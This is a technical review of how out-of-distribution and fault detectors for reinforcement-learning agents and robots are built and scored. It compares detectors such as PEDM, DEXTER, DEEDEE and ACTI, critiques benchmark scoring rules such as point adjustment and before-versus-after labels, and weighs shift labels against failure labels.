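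An average over both kinds of test depends mostly on how many of each the suite contains. In a suite with only tests like the first and fifth rows, DEXTER would have the higher average if more than about 43% were noise tests, and PEDM would otherwise. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which has nine fault types, Mittag and colleagues found averages of 0.874 for PEDM and 0.839 for a detector based on time-series features, but the best detector varied with the fault. For an engineer who expects sticking motors, the results for that fault are more useful than the average. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both detectors together, which makes sense as long as the combination doesn't raise too many false alarms.

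DEXTER's lead on minor faults is less certain than its lead on correlated noise. When an AUROC falls below 0.5, Nasvytis and colleagues report 1 minus that value, reasoning that the agent can watch for unusually low scores as well as high ones. A detector that reliably ranks normal steps as more suspicious than faulty ones therefore appears to work. But choosing the direction this way requires labels, which a monitor wouldn't have.

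The rule would raise the Cartpole AUROCs of the isolation forest that Haider and colleagues tested from 0.23 to 0.77 for minor faults and from 0.42 to 0.58 for severe ones. DEXTER, which also uses isolation forests, averages 0.75 and 0.62 on the same faults. DEXTER may be responding to the settling phase at the start of the episode, as the simpler detector did. That would explain why a 1% fault looks easier to detect than one up to a hundred times larger.

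The alarm times are some evidence against this explanation, because DEXTER raised alarms on minor Cartpole faults after about 45 steps. But it was slower on all five severe faults, which is odd if the faults were causing the alarms. Running DEXTER on episodes without faults would help settle the question. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* reports such a check in six environments, where eight of 15 detectors appeared to find a shift in normal runs.

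### Two statistics instead of 794

DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each quantity in each window. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept its isolation forests and ten-step windows but used only two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are settings. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

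On Cartpole and Reacher, the two statistics average 0.86 in ARNO and 0.79 in ARNS, against 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. The paper also reports that DEEDEE beats PEDM in all 12 ARNO settings, but in its table PEDM scores higher on Reacher with strong one-step noise, at 0.87 against 0.82.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why a detector that doesn't measure correlation can detect correlated noise. Much of the reason is that correlation tends to move a window's average further from zero, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the values are independent, highs and lows tend to cancel, and the average of ten values has a standard deviation of 0.32. When each value carries over 95% of the last, they cancel much less, and the standard deviation is 0.92. A rule that flags windows with an average far from zero would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on a single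 stream of such noise. The version of DEEDEE that used only the average scored 0.80 on one-step noise in Cartpole at every noise level, though the comparison is rough because Cartpole has four such streams and a moving pole.

The other statistic, d, changes even more. Its expected value is 18 for independent noise and about 4 for correlated noise, because successive correlated values stay close together. Both statistics therefore pick up correlation indirectly, so the noise tests are easy for almost any detector that combines several steps. The tests reveal the weakness of detectors that score one transition at a time, such as PEDM, but they can't show whether the other 792 statistics are useful.

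DEEDEE's two statistics also don't match heavier detectors everywhere. On four of the five severe faults in Reacher, PEDM scores between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scores between 0.65 and 0.72. For four of the five fault types, DEEDEE scores the same on minor and severe faults. A detector that responds to a fault should detect a much larger one more easily, so these scores may again reflect something that happens in every episode.

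DEEDEE is therefore a useful baseline for correlated noise that needs little compute, though its success there reflects the choice of tests as much as the method. Aljaafari and colleagues call for harder benchmarks, including faults designed by an adversary. Testers could also make benchmarks harder without an adversary, by choosing correlations at different time lags that cancel out in both statistics.

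### A guarantee and its price

The scores so far are averages over chosen faults and do not bound how many other faults a detector will miss. Prashant and colleagues aim to provide such a bound. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state and reconstruct it using the current state as context. The networks should reconstruct a transition poorly if it was rare in training.

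They then run the policy in its training environment, collect the reconstruction errors of all five networks and sort them from smallest to largest. For a chosen δ, the threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition when all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches a fraction 1 − δ of OOD transitions.

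If δ is 0.05, the threshold lies near the bottom of the list, and about 95% of normal errors are above it. A single network will then catch at least 95% of OOD transitions if their errors tend to be at least as large as normal ones, but it will also flag about 95% of normal transitions. An alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would also catch about 95% of faults.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they require five networks to agree, but this also weakens the guarantee. If the networks' errors were independent, the false-alarm rate and the guaranteed detection rate would both fall to 0.95⁵, or 77%. The detector may catch many more faults than that in practice, but the calibration can't guarantee it because the calibration data contain no faults.

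The underlying technique, *conformal prediction*, is better suited to limiting false alarms. With a threshold 95% of the way up the list, a single network would flag only about 5% of normal transitions, but there is no guarantee of how many faults it would catch. Even the limit on false alarms requires new normal data to be interchangeable with the calibration data. That requirement is hard for an agent to meet, because successive steps of an episode depend on one another and retraining the policy changes which states it visits.

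The method detects altered environments well in the paper's own tests, which cover LunarLander, Ant, Pendulum and Cartpole, with 2,000 episodes each, half of them unaltered. Its AUROC is between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so these results don't test the guarantee at any particular δ.

They also change the ranking of the older detectors again. When random disturbances affect the actions in Cartpole, DEXTER scores 0.78 and PEDM 0.73. For severe action noise in the same task, Nasvytis and colleagues had found 0.55 and 0.98. The two tests differ in how strong the disturbances are and in how they mix normal and altered data, so the results don't contradict each other. In the tests with altered physics, Prashant and colleagues draw the new values at random from ranges that include the original.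 Gravity in Pendulum, normally 10, can be anything from 0.1 to 50, and an episode with a gravity of 10.1 still counts as altered.

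## How should a detector be scored when the data arrive one step at a time?

Test suites that switch on a fault partway through an episode usually count every step before the onset as ID and the rest as OOD, and compute an AUROC over the steps. A detector can do well on such a test without using any data from the machine. For example, if the fault begins at step 166 in every episode, a detector that outputs the step number as its anomaly score gives every OOD step a higher score than every ID step, so its AUROC is 1.0.

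Even with random onsets, the clock still scores 1.0 if a tester computes the AUROC separately for each episode, because the OOD steps come last. If the tester pools the steps of many episodes and the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere, the clock scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

Researchers who study time series, such as sensor logs, use the term run-to-failure bias when anomalies tend to lie near the end of their series. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found this bias in a popular Yahoo collection, where a program that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests that some of this bias may be unavoidable, since machines tend to work normally before they fail.

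*Matched-time negatives* remove the clock's advantage. The tester compares each step after the onset in a faulty run with the same step in a healthy run that started from the same random seed. The clock outputs the same number for both steps (300 at step 300), so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

Detectors' scores can rise or fall even during a healthy episode, as they did in Cartpole while the cart settled.

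### OOD-RL-Bench

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench, which uses matched-time scoring as its main measure. They demonstrate it on LunarLander, where a policy lands a spacecraft using eight readings, such as position, speed and tilt. At each step, the policy fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. The same trained policy flies every episode, and every shift begins at step 166 of 500. Each detector is trained on 30 episodes without a shift, then tested on 20 episodes for each of nine shifts.

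The benchmark also includes a *null baseline*, which measures how much a detector's score drifts when nothing is wrong. The tester takes healthy runs, labels every step from 166 onwards as OOD anyway, and computes the AUROC. Without drift, the result should be about 0.5. The matched-time figures below are averages over the nine shifts:

| Detector | What raises the score | Null baseline | Matched-time AUROC |
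|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | A next state far from every sampled prediction | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over a window of steps | 0.642 | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | A state in a sparse region of the healthy data | 0.376 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models that predict different next states | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction by a network trained on healthy data | 0.457 | 0.705 |
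| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the healthy average, scaled by normal variation | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Rapid separation from the most similar healthy path | 0.812 | 0.539 |
| CUSUM | Deviations that add up over time | 0.637 | 0.495 |

With before-versus-after labels, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.935 and Lyapunov divergence had 0.901. With matched-time scoring, PEDM's AUROC fell to 0.874 and Lyapunov divergence's fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. Kernel density gives higher scores to the early part of a healthy flight, so before-versus-after labels lower its AUROC.

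Subtracting the drift is a poor substitute for matched-time scoring. Mittag and colleagues also define an adjusted score, the before-versus-after AUROC minus the null baseline plus 0.5, but treat it only as a diagnostic. PEDM's adjusted score is 0.935 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.76, well below its matched-time result. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so even a perfect detector with PEDM's null baseline would have an adjusted score of only 0.825.

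### Recorded and live faults

For five of the nine shifts, the benchmark edits the readings in a finished recording. For the other four, it applies the fault in the simulator while the policy is flying:

| Shift | Method | What changes after the onset | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Recorded | Every reading has random errors | Time-series features | 0.999 |
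| Dropout | Recorded | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Recorded | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Recorded | All readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Recorded | Readings are up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | An engine command repeats | Kernel density | 0.919 |
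| Dynamics scaling | Live | Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live | Movements are too large when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Live | Movements grow larger over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 |

Faults in the actuators or dynamics must be tested in live runs because the policy reacts to them. With dynamics scaling, the simulator enlarges each movement before the policy chooses its next action, so the policy tries to correct the overshoot and may overshoot again. An edited recording would not include these reactions.

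The advantage of editing a recording is that the healthy and altered runs differ only in the edit. But the policy never receives the altered readings, so the five recorded shifts imitate a fault in the monitor's data feed. A faulty sensor that the policy relied on would also change the flight.

Kernel density does best on the stuck actuator, with a score of 0.919, even though it doesn't use the action. It does best because a stuck engine soon pushes the lander into unusual states. The score therefore measures how visible the consequences are, and is little evidence of whether a detector could trace them to the engine.

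Action-conditioned dynamics is the hardest shift, and its labels may be part of the reason. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as OOD, but the dynamics are abnormal only when the main engine fires. Suppose that happens in a share q of the steps, and a detector that judges one transition at a time catches all of them. Its scores on the remaining steps look normal, so its AUROC is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q

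If the engine fired on 27% of steps, this perfect detector would score about 0.64, the same as PEDM. A detector could do better only by using the fault's later effects on the flight. Scoring the main-engine steps separately would show whether PEDM's low score comes from the detector or from the labels.

The benchmark can also vary the strength of a fault. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.608 and an FPR95 of 70% when movements were 15% larger than normal, compared with 0.927 and 17% when they were 120% larger. A steady improvement like this, which DEEDEE's scores often lacked, is evidence that the detector responds to the fault itself.

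All these results come from one environment and one policy, with few episodes, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the framework. The results are good evidence that the scoring method matters, but much weaker evidence about which detector is best.

### A larger test with stricter controls

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, compares 15 detectors in six environments. They trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy as one observation in their statistics, because episodes from the same policy resemble one another.

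They also set the strength of each shift before running any detector, so they could not choose strengths that favoured their own method. They based the strengths on measurements such as how far the altered readings were from the healthy ones. Of the 54 combinations of shift and environment, 39 passed the screening. Only Gaussian noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator passed in all six environments, so the main results average over those four.

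The paper's new detector, ACTI, trains two models on healthy runs. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and action. The idea comes from physics, where researchers compare a process with its time reversal. Some healthy transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and comparing the two models was meant to cancel out this shared difficulty.

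At each step, ACTI subtracts the backward model's log-probability from the forward model's. It then measures how many standard deviations the difference is from the average for healthy runs at that step. If healthy runs average 2.0 at step 200 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then values of 3.5 and 0.5 both score 3. The final score is the average of these distances over the last 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest matched-time AUROC, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and was about 127 times as fast as PEDM. But a control showed that time reversal was not the reason. A version with only the forward model, using the same network size, calibration and averaging, had an AUROC that was not significantly different from ACTI's and raised alarms about two steps sooner. The researchers recommend using this forward-only version.

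Averaging over time made a clearer difference. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps to its delay. This gain is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores the prediction error at a single step. Much of that lead may therefore come from averaging. Averaging PEDM's score over 20 steps as well would test this.

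The follow-up also shows that a weak test can make an improvement look much larger than it is. In a pilot with one policy and before-versus-after labels, giving the model the action appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09, about nine times the gain in the main test.

The average of 0.958 mostly reflects performance on sensor faults, since three of the four shared shifts edit recordings. ACTI scored lower on some shifts that passed the screening in only some environments. In LunarLander, it scored 0.81 on dynamics scaling, 0.72 on gradual drift and about 0.68 on observation delay.

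Action-conditioned dynamics failed the screening in LunarLander because, for at least one of five policies, the action that triggers the fault made up less than 20% or more than 80% of healthy steps. If the main engine fired on fewer than 20% of steps in OOD-RL-Bench, a perfect single-step detector would score below 0.60. That would support the explanation based on labels, but the two studies used different policies.

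### When does the alarm go off?

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks steps, but a monitor on a working machine has to raise an alarm at a specific time. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM ranks steps best but takes an average of 271.9 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector takes 49.2.

PEDM is slow because its threshold is the highest score in held-out healthy data, the same rule that lowered its F1 score in HalfCheetah. The follow-up study set the threshold at the 95th percentile of healthy scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The two studies also used different environments and shifts, but the threshold rule is probably the main reason for the difference in delay.

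The average delay is hard to interpret because the benchmark records a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps. An average of 271.9 could mean that the detector caught every fault about 272 steps late, or that it caught 19% immediately and missed the other 81%. Reporting the share of faults detected, along with the average delay for those alone, would distinguish the two cases.

A short delay can also come from false alarms. For action-conditioned dynamics, the fastest detector in OOD-RL-Bench is CUSUM, with an average delay of 145.9 steps, but its AUROC is 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. In the follow-up study, most detectors flagged about 5% of healthy steps. Random alarms at that rate would have an average delay of about 20 steps, so PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps is only moderately better than chance. Both studies also measure delay from the onset to the next alarm and ignore earlier alarms.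 A detector that raised a false alarm at step 50 can get credit for a quick response at step 170, although an operator might have stopped the machine long before then.

### False alarms per episode

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for one step can be useless over a whole episode. If a detector flags a share p of healthy steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰:

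| Healthy steps flagged | Healthy episodes with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 5% |

To keep false alarms to one healthy episode in 20, the detector can flag only about one healthy step in 10,000.

Real steps are not independent, and false alarms tend to come in bursts. If a detector flags 1% of steps in bursts of 20, a 500-step episode contains 0.25 bursts on average, and about 22% of episodes have a false alarm. If the same 1% were flagged independently, an operator would be interrupted in nearly every episode. A tester therefore has to count false alarms per healthy episode directly, which takes many healthy episodes.

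### Adding up weak evidence

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, is a standard way to reduce false alarms without missing persistent faults. It dates from 1954 and keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their normal level:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

Here eₜ is the score at step t, ν is its average on healthy data, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, so low scores during a long healthy period can't cancel out high scores from a later fault. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold.

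In this example, ν is 1.0 and k is 0.3, so the method subtracts 1.3 from each score:

| Step | Machine | Score | Score − 1.3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | Healthy | 2.3 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Healthy | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Healthy | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | Faulty | 2.0 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Faulty | 1.8 | +0.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | Faulty | 2.2 | +0.9 | 2.1 |
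| 8 | Faulty | 1.9 | +0.6 | 2.7 |
| 9 | Faulty | 2.1 | +0.8 | 3.5 |

The highest single score comes from the healthy machine, so no threshold on individual scores could catch the fault without a false alarm. With a threshold of 2 on the running total, the alarm sounds at step 7, the third faulty step. Raising the threshold to 3 delays the alarm by two steps but makes a false alarm less likely.

The trade can be very favourable. Suppose healthy scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the fault raises their average by 1, and k is 0.5. A standard approximation gives these averages:

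| Threshold | Steps between false alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Doubling the threshold from 4 to 8 doubles the detection delay but cuts the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 50. At that same false-alarm rate, a threshold on individual scores would take about 500 steps to detect the same fault. A delay therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a fair comparison first sets every detector to the same rate.

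CUSUM came last in OOD-RL-Bench, even though most of the shifts persist to the end of the episode. This is probably because it assumes that healthy scores have the same average throughout. A lander behaves differently in flight than when touching down, and CUSUM adds up that harmless change as if it were a fault. Comparing each score with the healthy average for its step number, as ACTI does, should help. In the follow-up study, this calibration shortened ACTI's detection delay by 16 steps compared with using a single average.

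The follow-up also tested DEXTER with two alarm rules. The average delay was 46 steps with a threshold on individual scores, and 132 with a cumulative sum and a threshold based on the highest total in each healthy episode. The cumulative-sum rule is stricter and should raise false alarms in far fewer episodes, yet the two versions flagged similar shares of healthy steps, 4.9% and 4.2%, presumably because a cumulative sum stays high long after crossing its threshold.

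### Lessons from time-series research

Time-series researchers have seen that a scoring rule can make random alarms look excellent. For years, many used *point adjustment*, which counts every step of a labelled fault as detected if the detector flags any of them.

In a 1,000-step recording with one 100-step fault, a detector that flags 5% of steps at random flags about five faulty steps and 45 healthy ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.07. It also has a 99.4% chance of flagging the fault at least once. If it does, point adjustment counts all 100 faulty steps as detected, and the F1 score rises to about 0.82.

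*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed the effect on real data. On recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, random scores had an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for a whole fault only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it.

Point adjustment fails because one alarm during a fault earns credit for detecting the whole fault, while a false alarm is penalised only for the step on which it occurs. Agia's test of robot monitors avoids this by scoring each run as a whole, so a detector that raised alarms at random would misclassify nearly every successful run.

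When someone has to stop a machine in time, an early alarm matters more than flagging a large part of the fault. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version of point adjustment that gives credit only for an alarm within the first k steps of a fault. If k is 10, the random detector in the example has a 40% chance of getting credit instead of 99.4%. Other papers, such as *PaAno* (2026), avoid the problem by dropping point adjustment entirely.

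The test data can be as misleading as the scoring. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the 367 series in the Yahoo collection, each with a single line of basic code, such as a rule that flags unusually large jumps. Success on the collection is therefore little evidence that a detector is sophisticated. The result doesn't show that these rules would work on new data, because Wu and Keogh chose the settings separately for each series with the answers available.

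The dropout shift in OOD-RL-Bench might fail the same test. At a severity of 0.5, it sets each reading to zero with 40% probability. Six of the lander's eight readings vary continuously and should rarely be exactly zero in healthy flight. A rule that flags an exact zero in any of those six would catch 95% of the altered steps, so a score of 0.998 on dropout is not very informative.

Wu and Keogh also criticise datasets in which anomalies are too common, including some NASA recordings where a single anomaly makes up more than half the test data. In OOD-RL-Bench, 67% of the steps in each altered episode come after the onset. If steps are labelled by whether they come before or after the onset, a detector that raised an alarm at every step of these episodes would have an F1 score of 0.80.

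They also complain about wrong labels. A well-known record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but they found at least seven other events, including Independence Day, that deserved a label just as much. A detector that found those events would lose points. Injecting faults avoids most such disputes, but not all. In the gradual-drift shift, the first step labelled as OOD has normal dynamics because the drift starts from zero.

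Studies that share data and scoring rules can still test methods differently. *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 time-series studies and found that some took their validation data from the test set and others from the training set. Some also discarded the last incomplete batch of test data, so methods with different batch sizes were tested on different data. Qiu and colleagues built a common pipeline with 1,635 single-variable series and 29 multivariate datasets. On the single-variable series, older methods such as k-means clustering were among the best, while large pretrained models did relatively poorly.

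Even a sound measure can reward luck if researchers report only their best attempt. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this on 250 series from an archive that Wu and Keogh built to avoid the earlier flaws. The test counted how often the best of several random attempts, such as random walks and isolated spikes, reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score:

| Random attempts | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
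|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% of series | 2% of series |
| 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 41 | 60% | 8% |

AUROC is probably weak here mainly because scores can change slowly. If the scores were random and independent, the AUROC for an anomaly of 101 steps, the archive's median, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03. A random walk stays high or low for long periods, so it can be high throughout an anomaly by luck. Detectors that average over time also have slowly changing scores, so their results on a single episode can vary a great deal too. Reporting the best of five trials, as Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did for Cartpole, is therefore especially risky for sequential data.

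Lyu recommends precision-recall measures because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous steps, which is only 0.34% in the median series. These measures lose that advantage with matched-time negatives, because half the scores then come from faulty runs and a random detector's expected precision is 50%. Testers who use matched-time negatives need to report the average over all runs and the number of runs, whichever measure they choose.

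## Should a benchmark reward detecting shift or predicting failure?

A benchmark can use *shift labels*, which mark episodes whose conditions differ from training, or *failure labels*, which mark episodes in which the policy fails. The choice can change which detector ranks first. In PEDM's Cartpole tests, severe faults reduced the policy's reward by only 2%, but PEDM scored well for detecting them because the tests used shift labels. With failure labels, many of the same alarms would probably have counted as false.

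### One hundred episodes with two winners

Suppose a tester runs the parcel arm 100 times and moves its camera in half of the runs. The arm fails in 20 of the 50 shifted runs. It fails in 10 of the 50 normal runs because parcels slip. Detector A measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and detector B measures how much the policy's plans change from one moment to the next.

| Episodes | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
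|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, failed | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Shifted, succeeded | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Not shifted, failed | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Not shifted, succeeded | 40 | 3 | 4 |

Robot researchers often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives left unflagged. With shift labels, A flags 46 of 50 positives and leaves 46 of 50 negatives unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 92%. B flags 21 positives and leaves 37 negatives unflagged, for 58%. With failure labels, A flags 20 of 30 failures and leaves 40 of 70 successes unflagged, for 62%. B flags 27 failures and leaves 63 successes unflagged, for 90%.

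Making A better at detecting shift wouldn't close the gap. A perfect shift detector would flag exactly the 50 shifted runs and would still have a balanced accuracy of 62% on failure labels. If the shifts were harsher and 45 of those 50 runs failed, the same detector would score 85%. Results on failure labels therefore depend partly on how harmful the tester's shifts are.

### The case for shift labels

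Shifts are easier to label than failures. Good robots seldom fail, and engineers rarely know in advance how they will. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, a tester who runs 10,000 episodes can expect only one failure, far too few to compare two detectors. But testers get a labelled shift every time they move a camera. That label also stays valid when the policy is retrained, while failure labels have to be collected again because the new policy may succeed where the old one failed.

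A shift can also be visible before anything goes wrong. A drone that detects unfamiliar fog before take-off can stay on the ground, even if nobody has recorded a crash in fog.

Shifts matter to an operator even while the robot still completes its task, because they undermine other safeguards. For example, many failure detectors rely on conformal prediction, whose limit on false alarms may not hold once conditions change. Monitoring inputs in their own right also has regulatory precedent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA treats a system's input and output as separate monitoring targets.

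### The case for failure labels

An operator deciding whether to stop a robot mainly needs to know whether it will fail if it continues. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to failure. For instance, some of the unfamiliar actions that DOSER flags in offline training are better than the logged ones. A detector that only looks for unfamiliar conditions will also miss failures in familiar ones.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging an image classifier's monitor by whether it detects the classifier's errors. To show how this differs from detecting OOD data, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of ID and OOD data, with two networks each. Some of the OOD sets contained only new classes, which the classifier must get wrong. Even with these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors,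 because the classifier also made mistakes on ID images.

That 7% is probably too low for ordinary use, because these tests contain so many OOD images. One of the classifiers was right on 93.7% of normal CIFAR-10 images. A perfect OOD detector would catch 94% (1 ÷ 1.063) of that classifier's errors if half of all images showed new classes, but only 14% if 1% did, because most of the errors would then be on familiar images.

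The labels also changed how real monitors compared. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues tested, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of classifier errors, but it had no such lead in catching OOD images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies the same distinction to camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model errors.

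Guérin and colleagues add that errors are easier to define than shifts, because judging whether a prediction is wrong doesn't require a cut-off between in-distribution and OOD images. When they brightened images step by step, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but there was no obvious step at which the images became OOD.

This last argument is weaker for robots because a person has to decide what counts as failure, and that decision can be somewhat arbitrary. In one of the robot studies below, a run fails if the robot hasn't finished after 220 actions. It is also unclear when a failure occurs. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out that a robot may grasp a carrot perfectly and fail only when placing it in a bowl. Marking every step of that run as a failure would mislabel the good grasp.

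### An alarm tied to expected cost

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) combines shift detection with failure prediction by defining new environments as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. If a drone meets fewer obstacles than in training, its environment has changed but does not count as OOD.

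Their method has two steps. In a grasping task, for example, the loss is 0 if the robot arm lifts an object properly and 1 if it doesn't. First, they train the policy on 500 simulated mugs and use PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, to compute an upper bound on its expected loss for mugs of this kind. The bound is the average training loss plus a penalty that grows with how far training moved the policy from a starting point fixed in advance, and shrinks with more training environments. In this example, the bound is 0.10 and holds with 99% probability.

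Second, the robot tries n new objects, and the detector raises an alarm if

average cost − √(ln(1/δ′) ÷ 2n) > 0.10

The square root allows for bad luck in a small sample, and δ′ is the chance that this allowance is too small. With δ′ at 0.04 and ten objects, the allowance is 0.40, so it takes at least six failures to trigger the alarm. To detect that the failure rate has risen to 20%, the robot would need about 160 objects.

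If performance is no worse in the new environments than in the training ones, the two risks add up to at most a 5% chance of an alarm (1% + 4%). This chance is calculated over repetitions of the whole procedure, with new training data and new test objects each time. It does not mean that a given alarm is 95% likely to be right, although the paper sometimes words it that way. Suppose performance really is worse on one batch of objects in 100, and the detector catches it. If the detector also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 99 batches, only about 17% of its alarms are correct. The guarantee also assumes that the objects are drawn independently from one source and that the batch size is fixed in advance, so checking after every object would weaken it.

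A matching test declares the environments safe when costs are low enough, and between the two the detector returns "unknown".

In simulation, Farid and colleagues gave a drone a new arrangement of obstacles that barely changed its expected cost. MSP, the classifier-confidence baseline, flagged every batch of test environments, and a related method called MaxLogit flagged 98.6%. The task-driven detectors flagged 0.1%. In tests with a real drone, they also detected strong wind from a fan, although the policy's depth images do not show wind. But after ten real flights through gaps narrower than those in training, the evidence was still too weak to raise an alarm.

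The main drawback is that the robot has to incur penalties before they can count as evidence. A graded penalty reduces this problem because it rises as the drone passes closer to an obstacle, so near misses count as evidence before any crash.

Task-driven detection still does not predict individual failures. In the example with 100 episodes, moving the camera raises the failure rate from 20% to 40%, so the shift counts as OOD under Farid and colleagues' definition, but 30 of the 50 runs with the moved camera succeed.

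### Predicting failure with and without examples

Robotics researchers have since tested whether detectors can predict the outcome of a single run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score uses a network trained to turn familiar observations into noise that follows a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce unusually large values, which raise the score.

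They tested it on four simulated tasks from robomimic and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The shifts included a camera raised by 10 cm partway through a run, a crumpled towel and a towel of a new colour. The labels recorded success or failure. Average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use the best of several scores in each setting, so a user who had to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

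With thresholds calibrated under normal conditions, most detectors flagged most of the shifted runs on the real robot, including successful ones. Under failure labels, the flags on successful runs are false alarms. But Xu and colleagues note that these runs were often slow or jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't record this loss of quality, which is a reason to keep shift labels as well.

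*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that combines two signals much like A and B. One measures how unfamiliar the observations are, and the other measures how widely the policy's possible next actions are scattered. FIPER raises an alarm only when both are high. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed the objects' sizes, the objects' starting positions or the positions of targets.

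| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal high | 100% | 95% |
| Both high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |

The first two rows use the same type of threshold and show that one signal alone is far too sensitive on these tasks. FIPER trains only on successful runs, but the researchers chose its window length and threshold type based on performance across the test tasks. That choice uses failure labels, so the results are somewhat optimistic. They chose the competing methods' settings the same way.

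Römer and colleagues also sorted runs into the four groups in the example above. On average, both signals were higher in unshifted failures than in shifted successes, which is the order a failure predictor needs. This is encouraging, but a competing clustering method also gave failures higher average scores while flagging 76% of successful runs.

*SAFE* (2025) instead learns from both successful and failed runs. It monitors *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. People can give these policies instructions that never appeared in training, so a monitor that treated every new task as a failure would make the policies useless. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's internal features to predict whether a run will fail, then tests the network on tasks left out of its training.

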